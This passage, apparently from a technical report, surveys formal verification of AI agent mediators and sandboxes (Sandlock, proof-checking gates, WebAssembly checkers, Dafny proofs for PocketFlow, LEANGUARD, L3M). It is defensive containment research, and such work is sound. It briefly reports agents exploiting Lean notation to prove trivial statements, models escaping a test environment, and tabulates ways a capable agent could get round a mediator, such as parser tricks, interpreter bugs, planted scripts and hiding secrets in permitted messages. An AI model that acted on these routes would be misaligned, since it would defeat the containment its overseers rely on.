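The kernels in the 2021 proofs range from about 2,300 machine instructions for the smallest build of EducRTOS to about 10,000 for ASTERIOS. The agent system Anima OS has about 286,000 lines of Rust. A line of Rust usually compiles to several instructions, but even if each compiled to only one, Anima OS would be almost 29 times as long as ASTERIOS. It is in the same size range as GCOS III, which Anderson's panel thought far too large to analyse.

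This figure is high for an agent runtime because Anima OS includes a whole operating system. PocketFlow's developers, by contrast, advertise it as a 100-line framework. A repository's total length is of limited use as evidence, though. Yu excludes the size of the Metis runtime from the evidence because size doesn't validate any of the runtime's mechanisms. The length that matters for a proof is that of the code that has to be correct for the policy to hold, and designers can shrink that code without shrinking the rest.

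### Interpreters and generated code

The language a runtime is written in can be an obstacle, as well as its size. Many agent runtimes are written in Python or TypeScript. The Python interpreter reads one instruction of the script, jumps to the routine for that kind of instruction, and repeats. TypeScript compiles to JavaScript, which most engines partly translate into machine code while the program runs (just-in-time compilation).

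Almost every feature of such a system runs into something that BINSEC/CODEX handles badly:

| Feature of the runtime | What it looks like in the executable | Why the kernel analysis struggles |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | The same routines execute every line of every script | The analyser merges states that reach the same instruction, so it mixes up different lines of the script |
| Just-in-time compiler | The program writes new instructions into memory and jumps to them | The analysis relies on the code staying as it is in the file |
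| Garbage collection | Objects appear, disappear and sometimes move | It needs a general-purpose memory allocator after start-up |
| Dynamic loading | Libraries and plug-ins enter the process later | The analyser can't decode instructions that it doesn't have |
| Nested data and calls | Functions call themselves | The analyser repeats its analysis of a function at each call, which never ends with recursion |
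| Background threads | Several threads may update shared queues without locks | Complex lock-free code causes false alarms |

The interpreter would remain a problem even if somebody solved all the others. A proof about the Python interpreter's executable could show that the interpreter never crashes, but not that the script checks the "cc" line of an email. To cover the script, the analyser would have to treat it as part of the initial memory, much like a kernel's user image, and keep a separate state for each position in it. This is possible in principle, but the analyser would have to handle the complexity of the script and the interpreter together.

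Rewriting the whole runtime in a compiled language would remove the interpreter and the generated code, but probably not the memory allocator, the recursion or most of the code's length. A more promising approach is to leave the runtime as it is and move the few decisions that matter out of it.

### A separate process that holds the passwords

The simplest way to do this is to write the core as a small native program, run it in its own process under its own user account, and give the mail password only to the core. The Python runtime can then send mail only through the core.

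This changes which code the proof has to cover. In the definition of takeover, P becomes the core's process, and the Python runtime is treated as part of the attacker. The havoc model already allows any request in any order, so it covers any request from a faulty or malicious plug-in in the Python process. The runtime can therefore be any size, and its developers can change it without affecting the proof.

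The separation fails if the Python process has a copy of the password or another way to reach the mail server. The core therefore has to hold whatever makes the effect possible, which sometimes includes data. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a mediator that keeps a traveller's passport. The agent can ask the mediator to send the passport to a consulate but never receives its contents, so it can't leak them by another route.

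### Fixed rules in the operating system

Some decisions don't need a core at all, because the operating system can make them. Sandlock, the Linux sandbox by Wang and Zheng, makes each decision at the earliest point where the software has enough information to get it right:

- Landlock, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary process give up access, enforces rules about file paths and TCP ports.
- A system-call filter blocks some calls outright.
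- A supervisor process handles calls whose answer depends on run-time data, such as the host that a program wants to connect to.

If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule without a race, Sandlock denies the operation.

The supervisor has to avoid the time-of-check faults described earlier. When a program asks to connect to a server, the kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the address out of the program's memory, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself, on a duplicate of the program's socket. It never lets the original call continue, because the kernel would then read the address again, and another thread could have changed it since the check.

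Commands need more drastic treatment because the kernel has to read their arguments itself. The supervisor freezes every task that could write to the same memory before it inspects the arguments. Wang and Zheng still warn against relying on a command's name, since an attacker can rename a program or write a new one that does the same thing.

Sandlock has about 7,000 lines of Rust and adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time. Kernel-enforced port rules add no time to network calls. If the supervisor handles every message, a short exchange between two sandboxed programs takes 55 microseconds instead of 20. Neither delay matters for an agent that waits 0.1 to 10 seconds for each model response.

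These results are measurements and tests, though, not proofs. Sandlock behaved correctly in all ten of the paper's checks of what it should allow and deny. It also relies on the Linux kernel, which is far too large to verify with the 2021 method, and on the agent runtime that sets its policy. Fixed rules therefore shrink the core, but the trusted base remains large. They are still attractive because most Linux users already depend on the kernel, and a person can read a rule such as "write only in this folder" in a few seconds.

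### A checker for the agent's own proofs

In the design of Ciliberto and colleagues, the agent has to prove that a call is acceptable. A program called the Airlock only checks the proof, whereas a mediator normally has to determine whether the call is acceptable.

The people who set the policy write a constraint C, which every state has to satisfy, and a model D of each tool. D(i, s, s′) means that calling the tool with input i in state s could lead to state s′, during the call or at its end. The agent may see only part of the state, written View(s). To make a call after seeing v, it has to prove this statement:

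for every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s),
 (1) some s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and
 (2) every s′ that satisfies D(i, s, s′) also satisfies C.

Condition 2 ensures that the call can't break the constraint, regardless of any state hidden from the agent or how the tool responds. Condition 1 is needed because the model may leave some calls out. A call with no outcomes in the model would satisfy condition 2 automatically, even though the real tool might still do something.

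Suppose an agent may spend at most 2,000 euros on a hotel for three nights. A simple policy that caps each night at 600 euros keeps the total within the budget, but it forbids one night at 900 followed by two at 500, which costs only 1,900. No cap is necessary if the agent must prove before each booking that the total will stay within 2,000. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that a gate requiring such proofs is the most permissive safe one for the chosen models and the agent's view. If no algorithm can decide a contract's statements, any mediator that decides by itself and never allows an unsafe call must also reject some safe ones.

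The Airlock has to write the statement that the agent must prove. Lean lets users define their own notation, so an agent that supplies source text could make the required statement mean "True" and then prove that. According to the paper, agents have exploited notation in this way in a system for submitting Lean proofs. The Airlock should therefore build the statement in the internal language of Lean's checker, where the agent's notation has no effect. It runs the checker in a separate process and accepts each proof for one call only.

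The state may also change while the agent is looking for a proof, so each request specifies how many steps of the Airlock's control routine the proof allows for. The Airlock refuses the call if more steps have passed.

This design takes the hard reasoning out of the core, but it adds a proof checker and a model of every tool. If the model of a payment tool omits a fee, a correct proof can still let the agent exceed the budget. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theory in Lean, but have yet to measure how long agents take to find proofs or how long the Airlock takes to check them. A proof checker is also hard to verify with the kernel method, because it works through deeply nested expressions and so typically needs recursion and memory allocation. The design seems excessive for an email allowlist, which needs only a lookup, but makes more sense for budgets and other limits that depend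 on a series of actions.

### WebAssembly and eBPF

Another approach is to accept code only in a format that makes dangerous actions easy to rule out, such as WebAssembly, which the agents in Anima OS use. Compilers can produce WebAssembly from C, Rust and many other languages. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and cannot jump to arbitrary addresses. A second compiler turns the program into machine code and inserts checks where necessary.

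eBPF is a similar format for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Before loading a program, the kernel's eBPF verifier follows the paths the program could take and tracks the possible values in each register. It rejects the program if it might access forbidden memory or never finish, and it gives up after examining a million instructions. Because accepted programs run inside the kernel, errors in this verifier are serious. In the fault catalogued as CVE-2020-8835, it got the bounds of 32-bit operations wrong, so an accepted program could read and write kernel memory it should not have reached.

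Dejaeghere and Gbadamosi (2023) point out that programs in both formats can reach outside themselves only through a list of permitted functions, called "helpers" in eBPF and the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) in WebAssembly. WebAssembly is usually more practical for agents because it can hold ordinary tools and plug-ins, while Wang and Zheng note that loading eBPF programs that make access decisions generally requires administrator rights.

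WebAssembly's protection depends on the compiler that inserts the checks. An optimization in the Lucet compiler once let malicious code escape the sandbox and read arbitrary memory. In response, Johnson, Thien and colleagues introduced VeriWasm in *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify") in 2021. VeriWasm examines the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

VeriWasm uses abstract interpretation, like the kernel analysis, but asks much simpler questions. Lucet reserves 8 gigabytes of addresses for each program. The program can use the lower half, and any access to the upper half stops it. Each memory access has an address of the form

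base + offset₁ + offset₂.

If both offsets are below 2³², or 4 gigabytes, the address must lie within the 8 gigabytes. VeriWasm therefore only needs to determine which registers hold the base and which hold a number below 2³². Similar checks cover the stack, the global variables and the targets of jumps and calls.

VeriWasm doesn't track what the program stores in its main memory, and it checks each function separately, assuming that a call to another function may change every register. As a result, it can handle programs much larger than the kernels. The 103 programs it checked for the hosting company Fastly each had between 501 and 3,123 functions, while ASTERIOS has 329. The median check took 1.85 seconds and the longest about three minutes. VeriWasm raised no false alarms on any of the study's 119 programs. Johnson and colleagues considered it fast enough for nightly builds but too slow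 for just-in-time compilation.

They also proved VeriWasm's method correct in Coq, a program for machine-checked proof, and found serious mistakes in their early version. One was the assumption that a called function would restore certain registers, which a malicious function need not do. The proof covers a simplified language of 19 instructions and leaves out the disassembler that translates machine code into that language.

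The same distrust of compilers has led to other designs. *Isolation Without Taxation* (2021) extends VeriWasm with stronger checks, so that programs can enter and leave the sandbox without extra protective code. In *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (2022), Bosamiya, Lim and Parno explore two ways to produce code that is provably confined from the start, one of which uses machine-checked proofs. VeriWasm itself accepts only code from Lucet, and its entry in the Rust software index Lib.rs (*VeriWasm*, 2021) lists no release after October 2021.

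### Making the checker itself easy to prove

In *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025) check ARM machine code directly instead of using WebAssembly. They simplify the rules until the checker is just a list of permitted instructions, which a program may use in any order.

The sandbox starts at an address whose lower 32 bits are zero, and register x21 always holds this address. Apart from some special cases, such as the stack, a program can access memory only through register x18. The only permitted way to set x18 is to combine the upper 32 bits of x21 with the lower 32 bits of another register, so the result always lies inside the 4-gigabyte sandbox.

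To prove the checker correct, they wrote an invariant of about 20 lines describing where these registers may point. An automatic solver then showed that each permitted instruction, run from any state satisfying the invariant, accesses nothing outside the sandbox and either preserves the invariant or stops the program. Any sequence of permitted instructions that starts from such a state therefore stays inside the sandbox too.

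The proof took about 20 hours on 160 processor cores for each of the system's two memory layouts, but it doesn't have to be repeated for each program. It revealed no faults in the checker, although it exposed gaps in the written specification. Earlier versions were unsafe because some permitted instructions changed registers in ways the developers hadn't expected. The proof assumes that the functions a program calls to affect the outside world are correct.

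Those functions matter most for an agent because they provide access to files and the network. Johnson, Laufer and colleagues verified a version of them for WebAssembly in *WaVe* (2023), which implements the 45 functions of WASI in about 7,300 lines of Rust. The automatic verifier Prusti proves that each program stays within its own memory and folder and connects only to addresses on a list.

A fault in another runtime, Wasmer, shows why such a proof is useful. Its function for deleting a folder checked the path that the program supplied and computed a safe version, but then passed the original path to the operating system, so a program could delete folders outside its own. The developers had used the same check correctly in eight other functions. WaVe's description of the system call requires the path to lie inside the program's folder, so Prusti would reject this code wherever it appeared.

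People must still correctly write 43 lines of policy and 567 lines describing the operating system. Random testing of these descriptions found no faults. WaVe ran about as fast as Wasmtime, a runtime in commercial use. However, the proof covers Rust source code, and the project's repository, PLSysSec's *WaVe* (2021), was last changed in October 2023.

These tools confine a program, but none of them proves that a mediator makes the right decisions. *Cage* (2024) points out that programs compiled to WebAssembly remain vulnerable to buffer overflows within their own memory. If a mediator written in C stored its allowlist there, an attacker might overwrite the list without leaving the sandbox. WebAssembly is therefore more useful for confining the agent's tools and plug-ins than for protecting the mediator.

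*CHC-based Automated Verification of WebAssembly Programs* (July 2026) comes closer to checking decisions. It translates a WebAssembly program into logical rules that existing solvers can handle, then tries to prove that the program never reaches certain marked instructions. A developer could mark the point where a mediator is about to send mail to an address outside the allowlist. The paper defines its method for an idealized subset of WebAssembly.

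### Splitting a mail-and-files runtime

Suppose our example agent, with its workspace, allowlist and limit of 50 steps, has a runtime written in Python with parts like those of Metis. Yu counts the permission gate, the dispatcher, the tools' declarations and even the data fields from model providers as part of what must be trusted in Metis, and we want that trusted set to be much smaller for our agent.

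Reading files is a good candidate for a fixed rule, since "only in the workspace" doesn't depend on anything that happens at run time. But the policy counts every effect as a step, and a core that never sees the file reads can't count them. Either the core has to open the files, which brings in the path handling that went wrong in Wasmer, or the limit has to change. Let's say the company accepts a limit of 50 emails in place of 50 steps. Landlock can then handle the files, and the core only has to handle mail:

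1. Receive a request with a fixed layout: up to ten recipients, a subject and a body, each with a maximum length.
2. Compare every recipient with the allowlist, including those on the "cc" and "bcc" lines.
3. Reject line breaks in the subject. Some mail programs read the recipients from the message's header, where a line break followed by "Bcc:" could add Mallory.
4. Check the counter and raise it by one.
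5. Build the message and pass it on for sending.

The fixed layout keeps JSON, whose nested structure tends to lead to recursion, out of the core. Maximum lengths make a memory allocator unnecessary, and handling one request at a time avoids lock-free code. Analysing such a program with BINSEC/CODEX would be much like analysing an embedded kernel, except that a kernel controls the hardware directly, while the core must use Linux system calls to receive and send data. The analyser would need a description of how those few calls affect the core's memory, similar to the one in WaVe.

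The connection to the mail server is harder to place because it needs encryption code, which is probably far longer than the five steps above. The company could put this code in a separate sender process that holds the password and accepts messages only from the core. The sender would then be part of the trusted base, although the proof wouldn't cover it. A fault in the sender matters less if the mail server can enforce the same allowlist.

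Everything else stays in Python. If the core, the sender and the Linux kernel work correctly, these are the worst results of a fault there:

| Function outside the core | What a fault could do |
|---|---|
| Turning the model's text into a request | Send a message to Bob that was meant for Alice |
| Building prompts and keeping the history | Mislead the model into sending something the user didn't want |
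| Retrying failed calls | Send the same message repeatedly, until the limit |
| Running plug-ins | Read any file in the workspace and mail it to Alice or Bob |
| Showing activity to the user | Hide what the agent has sent |

The last of these would be more serious if users could approve new addresses during a task. A faulty display could show "Alice" while the runtime sent the core a request to add Mallory, or the runtime could send an answer the user never gave. The core would then need to show the address and receive the reply without going through the Python process.

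With a fixed allowlist, a fault in the Python code can cause at most 50 emails, all to Alice or Bob. Those emails could still contain a confidential report that Bob isn't supposed to see. To prevent this, the core would have to track which files the text came from, so it would need to handle the files after all, along with a label for everything the agent reads. Each rule of this kind makes the policy more useful but adds to the code in the core.

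## Verifying the mediator's source code against every possible agent action

Even a small core needs a proof that its checks hold for every request the agent could make. In the nearest published example, which works from source code, Moon and Varshney proved in May 2026 that a version of PocketFlow's dispatch loop never emits an effect outside its policy, whatever actions the model outputs. They call the method containment verification.

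In Dafny, programmers state conditions next to the code. The tool turns these conditions into logical formulas and uses an automatic solver to check them, according to its user's guide.

### The havoc model and the empowered transition

In the havoc model, the language model may return any value of the right type. For PocketFlow, this type is Action, which lists the kinds of action that the mediator accepts, with their arguments. The term "havoc" comes from verification languages, where it is a command that gives a variable an arbitrary value.

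Like the empowered transition, the havoc model replaces the untrusted party with every action that party could take, so it also can't prove a mediator safe if that safety depends on the AI model not taking some of those actions.

The processor limits what an untrusted user program can do, while a type declaration limits the untrusted AI model. The havoc model makes the proof much easier because it delivers one value and changes nothing else, whereas an empowered transition can also overwrite any memory that the hardware leaves open. However, the havoc model is accurate only if the agent has no other way to act.

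Moon and Varshney represent the model as an oracle, which they define as any function from the history of a run to the next action. This definition covers an attacker who behaves well for forty steps before doing anything harmful. It also covers models that choose at random, because fixing the outcomes of the random draws leaves an ordinary function.

### Two state machines and a theorem

A labelled transition system is like the transition system for kernels, except that each step also carries an action and an event. We write

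s —a/e→ s′

if action a in state s can produce event e and lead to state s′. Every state must have at least one possible step for every action, so the description of the mediator can't leave out what happens after a refusal.

The proof uses two of these systems. The abstract system M describes safe behavior at the boundary with the outside world, and the implementation I also includes the bookkeeping of a real program. Both accept the same actions, and each has a policy of the form Π(s, a, e, s′), as in the mail example.

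A relation R pairs states of M with states of I, and a relation Q pairs their events. I *refines* M if three conditions hold:

- **R1.** The starting states match: (s_M⁰, s_I⁰) ∈ R.
- **R2.** Whenever (s_M, s_I) ∈ R and I can take a step s_I —a/e_I→ s_I′, M can take a step s_M —a/e_M→ s_M′ with the same action, such that (s_M′, s_I′) ∈ R and (e_M, e_I) ∈ Q.
- **R3.** For every pair of steps matched in this way, Π_M(s_M, a, e_M, s_M′) implies Π_I(s_I, a, e_I, s_I′).

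**Soundness theorem.** Suppose that (A1) every step of every run of M satisfies Π_M, for every possible sequence of actions, and (A2) I refines M. Then every step of every run of I satisfies Π_I, whichever oracle chooses the actions.

The proof is short:

1. Take any oracle and any run of I that it can produce.
2. By R1, the run starts in a state that matches the start of M.
3. By R2, M can match the first step with the same action and end in a matching state. The same argument applies to the second step, and so on, which gives a whole run of M with the oracle's actions.
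4. A1 covers all sequences of actions, including this one, so every step of M's run satisfies Π_M.
5. By R3, every step of I's run satisfies Π_I.

At no point does the proof use how the oracle chose its actions.

The hard part is establishing A1 and A2 for a real program. Both need invariants, and Dafny checks that they hold at the start and that each step preserves them. For PocketFlow, the invariant of I includes the conditions that the length of the recorded history agrees with the step counter and that the counter never exceeds its limit. A person has to write these invariants, whereas BINSEC/CODEX computes a kernel's invariant automatically.

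### Two actions in PocketFlow

PocketFlow represents an agent as a graph. Each node does one job and emits an action, and the runtime follows the edge labeled with that action to the next node. The verified interface has four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read only paths under a workspace folder, call only allowlisted tools, and take at most a fixed number of steps.

Suppose the workspace is /work/, the allowlist contains only a search tool, and the limit is 50 steps. Here is what happens to two actions from the starting state, if we assume that a refusal leaves the state unchanged:

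| | Permitted action | Refused action |
|---|---|---|
| Action a | Read /work/notes.txt | Call the shell |
| Check | The path starts with /work/, and steps remain | The shell is not on the allowlist |
| Event e | A read of /work/notes.txt | No effect |
| State s′ | One recorded read, one step taken | No reads, no steps |
| Why Π is true | The read is inside the workspace | Nothing happened |

For R2, M needs a matching step in each case. It can match the read by recording the same path, and the refusal by doing nothing. If the programmer forgot to check the allowlist, I could take a step whose event is a shell call. A1 requires all of M's steps to be safe, so M would have no matching step, and Dafny would reject the proof before anyone ran the agent.

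The policy is weaker than it sounds because the final lemma's condition on reads, StartsWith(path, workspace_root), only compares text. The path /work/../home/passwords starts with /work/, but the two dots lead out of that folder. The guarantee therefore depends on other code to resolve each path first. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime from Amazon that treats paths more carefully. The paper proves that the runtime's file tools cannot name a path that climbs out of the agent's folders. A path's text doesn't show whether it goes through a symbolic link, so L3M checks for links at run time.

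The PocketFlow lemma also checks only the name of each tool. If a mail tool were on the allowlist, the agent could copy Mallory on every message. The general theory allows Π to examine a tool's arguments, but somebody has to write that policy and prove it.

### Specifications and proofs written by language models

Writing two state machines and a refinement proof by hand takes a long time. Moon and Varshney gave the job to language models, in a pipeline that is itself a PocketFlow program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the code and Claude Opus 4.7 does the writing and reasoning. The pipeline has seven phases:

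1. Map the agent's graph and what each edge has to guarantee.
2. Write a typed contract for the nodes.
3. For each dispatch path, such as the one from a document reader to the node that limits the loop, write the policy, the two relations and the invariant.
4. Test the specification for signs that it is trivial.
5. Run Dafny.
6. Classify any failure.
7. Repair the proof and return to phase 4.

The repair phase can change only the proof file. The model that derives the policy in phase 3 isn't given the implementation. If it were, it might write a policy that describes what the code does, and faulty code would then satisfy it.

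The pipeline ran four times on two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents before it answers. Dafny accepted every final proof, although in one run a policy condition was true only because the list it described was always empty. Checking took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per dispatch path, so repeating the check after a change takes little time. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the units of text that language models process.

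For comparison, Claude Code used an average of 4.43 million tokens per solved task when Eisenach and colleagues tested it on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If the two papers count tokens in similar ways, a specification and proof for a small agent took fewer tokens than one benchmark task. We can't tell from four runs on two small agents how token use grows with the size of the runtime.

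### Effect exclusivity and the rest of the trusted base

The theorem is about modelled events. To apply it to real effects, Moon and Varshney assume *effect exclusivity*: every external effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface, and a modelled event represents it.

The first half is complete mediation, which an approved script can break. *ActPlane* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script containing a Git commit and runs it later.

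The second half can fail even if every call goes through the mediator. Suppose the event "read notes.txt" stands for a library function that also uploads a copy of the file. The proof is still correct, but the agent has leaked the file.

The guarantee also depends on these parts:

- **The output parser, the action provider and the shim.** Together they turn the model's text into an Action and pass it to the verified loop. They may choose the wrong action without breaking the policy, because the proof covers all actions. But if the parser runs part of the text as code, the attacker can act without the loop.
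- **Dafny.** Its verifier has to reject false proofs, and its compiler has to produce Python that behaves like the verified program.
- **The Python runtime and everything under it.** A bug in the interpreter, the operating system or the hardware is outside the theorem.
- **The policy Π_I.** If it doesn't express what people meant, the proof is about the wrong thing.

Moon and Varshney also list the relations R and Q. In principle nobody has to trust these, because the theorem's conclusion doesn't mention them. If Dafny has correctly checked R1 to R3 for some pair, it doesn't matter how anyone chose that pair.

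In tests with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, the compiled Python recorded only permitted events. This is useful evidence about the compiler and the shim, but it doesn't prove that they handle every possible action correctly.

### Compared with a proof from the executable

The kernel and PocketFlow proofs make similar assumptions about an attacker's intentions but cover quite different amounts of the running system:

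| | ASTERIOS | PocketFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the proof | The machine code that KRONO-SAFE ships | A Dafny version of the dispatch loop |
| Compiler | Outside the trusted base | Inside it |
| Software beneath the verified code | A bootloader | The Python interpreter and an operating system |
| Code that receives untrusted input | Analysed with the rest | Trusted |
| Untrusted code that writes to memory | Covered, within the hardware's limits | Left out |
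| Source of the invariant | The analyser | Language models, with Dafny checking |
| Policy | None needed | Written for the agent |

The code that receives untrusted input deserves attention because the kernel analysis found a fault there, in the routine that the beta version of ASTERIOS used to turn a system-call number into an address. In an agent runtime, the parser and the shim do this job. The proof would still succeed even if PocketFlow's shim had a similar fault.

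The lack of untrusted writes to memory matters because the compiled program's allowlist is an object in a Python process, where other code, such as a plug-in, can usually replace it. In the Dafny program, the allowlist is a constant, so no step can change it. The PocketFlow proof therefore assumes freedom from takeover, which the kernel proof establishes for the kernel.

The theorem is about a state machine written in Dafny, so its guarantee can extend only to the Python that Dafny compiles from that state machine. Anyone who installs the original PocketFlow package gets different code, which the guarantee does not cover.

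Developers can narrow this last gap without analysing machine code. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a multi-agent runtime written in Rust, with proofs in the Rust verifier Verus. Some of its proofs relate the runtime to an abstract model, much as R2 does. The deployed runtime now calls the verified function itself for one important decision, whether an agent's earlier reads are still up to date when it saves its work. The proofs are about agents interfering with each other's data, not about permissions, but a permission check could use the same arrangement. Developers would still have to trust the Rust compiler.

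Researchers have also worked on AI containment at the level of machine code. In the slides *Verification & Containment*, Kumar (2019) lists a "counterfactual oracle box" in x86 machine code among the results of 2018. An oracle here is an AI that only answers questions, so its container has far less to do than an agent's mediator. Kumar also notes that machine-checked proofs at this level can remove the need to trust compilers, linkers and operating systems.

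### What a more capable model changes

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models improve. In an earlier abstract on the ICML website, they wrote that the mediator must enforce the policy "for every possible AI output" and called the guarantee "invariant to model capability" over the modelled boundary. The revised abstract drops both phrases and refers to every *typed action value*. This is more accurate, because the model emits text and the proof begins only after that text has been parsed, but the body of the paper still makes the argument about capability.

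The theorem holds whether a highly capable model or a random number generator chooses the actions, because the proof covers every action available to either. A safety case that relies on the model's good behavior, or on a second model detecting bad behavior, lacks this coverage and may have to be made again for each new model.

But the theorem has the form "if the assumptions hold, no forbidden effect occurs". All we can conclude about a real system is that

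P(forbidden effect) ≤ P(at least one assumption fails).

Capability doesn't affect the implication, but it can affect the right-hand side, since the agent can attack several of the assumptions:

| Assumption | What a more capable agent might do |
|---|---|
| The parser only produces actions | Find text that makes it do something else |
| The Python runtime works correctly | Exploit an unknown bug in the interpreter or a library |
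| The agent has no other route | Discover an open connection, or plant a script for a user to run |
| The policy rules out what people want to prevent | Combine permitted actions, or hide a secret in a permitted message |
| Dafny's verifier and compiler are correct | Very little, if the agent had no part in writing or building the code |

Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a gap between the specification and the running system could defeat the guarantee. They see closing it as a matter of engineering effort on the mediator, independent of the AI's capability. That seems too optimistic, because how much effort is enough depends on how good the attacker is at finding what the engineers missed. The OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July 2026 exploited a previously unknown flaw. In an undated article on containing its own products, Anthropic writes that access boundaries are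 where "many of the most surprising security failures have occurred".

They are also too pessimistic about sandboxes. Their comparison of safety methods rates the highest achievable guarantee for sandboxing as "empirical", meaning it rests on tests. The proofs for seL4, Tock and the Nitro Isolation Engine show that isolation software can have a universal guarantee of its own. Such a proof would address the third row of the table, and partly the second, which the PocketFlow proof leaves open.

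A proof about the boundary cannot prevent harm from actions that the policy allows, as when an agent published an API key on GitHub. A more capable agent would probably be better at finding harmful combinations of permitted actions and at persuading a person to approve one.

### Toward larger frameworks

Moon and Varshney name LangChain, a widely used agent framework, as a natural next target. They expect the proof to need more cases as the interface allows more kinds of action. Five arXiv searches found no paper extending the PocketFlow proof to a larger framework, though one may exist. Other groups have since proved parts of larger mediators by different methods.

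*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider interface. Its 45 rules, written in 583 lines of Lean, govern 43 customer service tools for shops, airlines and telecoms. Each rule is a permit, a requirement or a prohibition. The guard allows a call if at least one permit applies, the call meets every requirement, no prohibition applies, and all the rules can be evaluated without error. Rules can also refer to past events, for example by requiring that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange.

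Sankar and colleagues proved that the function that makes this decision agrees with a separate definition of the rules in temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. The proof doesn't cover the adapter that reads the company's database and supplies the facts, or the assumption that every important call goes through the guard. It also doesn't show that the rules keep the database in an acceptable state. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that whoever writes a permission policy has to establish separately that every permitted call preserves the constraint that matters.

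L3M is closer to a complete runtime. It is written in Lean, and at startup it creates a token for each of the agent's permissions. Any operation that touches files, processes or the network takes a token as an argument, so a tool without the right token cannot express the call. Eisenach and colleagues proved properties of the individual checks, including the path check and the rule that a helper's permissions at creation never exceed its parent's.

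One of those proofs showed that a helper further down the chain can have access beyond the permissions recorded for the first agent, contrary to what one would naturally assume. Lean confirmed a counterexample one level down, where a helper also receives access to its parent's own branches in the version-control system Git, which the recorded permissions don't list. A correct statement of the limit has to include those branches at each level.

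Eisenach and colleagues state that "there is no session-wide safety theorem", and argue informally that the checks together make the runtime safe. PocketFlow therefore has a stronger theorem than L3M, but about a much smaller program. L3M's trusted base includes Lean's kernel and compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, and programs such as Git.

Eisenach and colleagues regard LLMbda as the closest earlier work on proving properties of the code that runs. It is a small language for agents with a verified interpreter that serves as the runtime. Its theorem is about information flow across a whole program, but LLMbda models the tools inside the program, whereas L3M's tools act on real files and processes.

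A theorem can also apply to every possible agent without covering the code. *PerMIT* (2026) proves in Lean that attackers cannot corrupt certain uses of an agent's long-term memory, whatever strategy the agent follows. It notes that the proof doesn't certify that its model matches a deployed runtime.

Dafny can be used for large systems. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how AWS used it to rebuild the engine that decides whether to authorize requests to its cloud services. The engine runs a billion times per second. The project took four years, partly because the new engine had to behave exactly like the old one. The engine only decides whether a request is permitted, so an agent runtime would also need proofs about what happens after that decision.

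Wider interfaces also allow actions that are harder to judge. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists ways agents depart from the classical theory of runtime monitors: a guard may misclassify actions, effects may be irreversible, actions can carry unlimited data, and untrusted text can steer what the agent proposes. PocketFlow's policy avoids the first problem because a program can compare a path or look up a tool's name without error. A program could not so easily check a rule against sending confidential information to the wrong person.

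A general shell is the extreme case, and Moon and Varshney concede that with one included, the guarantee is only as strong as the limits on the shell itself. Sankar and colleagues block general shell commands because their guard can't model the effects. Eisenach and colleagues' tests of L3M give some idea of how much such a restriction reduces what an agent can do. On 37 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts at each, L3M solved 41.7% with a shell and no review of its commands, but 27.0% with only tools whose effects were reversible or limited in advance. Claude Code, using the same model with its permission checks switched off, solved 59.5%, although L3M's developers had not yet tuned their prompts or tools.

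## Carrying the proof down to the executable

The PocketFlow proof depends on Dafny's compiler and on the Python interpreter. A mediator that compiles to machine code, such as the small mail core, has a shorter chain from source to processor, consisting of the compiler, the linker and the language runtime. The runtime is library code that starts the program and often manages its memory.

Compiled code can look very different from its source. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) gives an example from xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel. The C code finds a record's position in an array by dividing the difference between two addresses by 360, the size of one record. The compiler GCC replaces the division with code that shifts the difference right by three bits, which divides it by 8, then multiplies by the hexadecimal number 4fa4fa4fa4fa4fa5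 and keeps the last 64 bits of the result.

This works because 360 is 8 × 45, and the long constant is the inverse of 45 modulo 2⁶⁴. On an 8-bit machine the constant would be 165, since 45 × 165 = 7,425, which is 1 more than a multiple of 256. To divide 90 by 45, such a machine would compute 90 × 165 = 14,850 and keep the last eight bits, which equal 2. For 91, which is not a multiple of 45, the same steps give 167. The shortcut is correct here only because the difference between two records' addresses is always a multiple of 360. A proof about the C code assumes that GCC applied the shortcut correctly.

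One can avoid trusting the compiler by analysing the machine code automatically, by verifying the source code and checking the compiled code against it, or by having AI agents write a proof about the machine code.

### Memory safety from function prototypes

The team at CEA List has kept developing BINSEC/CODEX. OCaml's *The Codex static analysis library* describes a shared library, Codex, with one analyser for C and another for executables. Lemerre, Simonnet and colleagues offer the analyser for executables as open-source software in *binsec_codex*. The version there is a release candidate, 1.0-rc4, dated January 2026 in a build log from opam-repo-ci (2026).

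The main advance since the kernel proofs is a richer set of types. *A Dependent Nominal Physical Type System for Static Analysis of Memory* (Simonnet, Lemerre and Sighireanu, 2024) uses these types to prove *spatial memory safety*, meaning that the program never reads or writes outside the object a pointer is supposed to point into. The analyser needs the program, the name of a starting function, and a file of prototypes giving the types of each function's arguments and result. A standard tool can extract a first version of this file from C source, and a person then refines it until the false alarms disappear.

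Their first example comes from the message boxes of an industrial microkernel. A box holds a length and a pointer to a circular list of messages, and each message points to a buffer of that length. The types in C say only that the length is an integer and the buffer is a pointer to characters. The new types can express the connection:

- A *message(n)* is a pointer to another *message(n)* and a pointer to n characters.
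- A *message box* is, for some n, an integer equal to n and a pointer to a *message(n)*.

BINSEC's *A Dependent Nominal Physical Type System for Static Analysis of Memory* (2024), a short summary of the paper, applies this to a function that fills every buffer in a box with zeros. In outline, the analyser can

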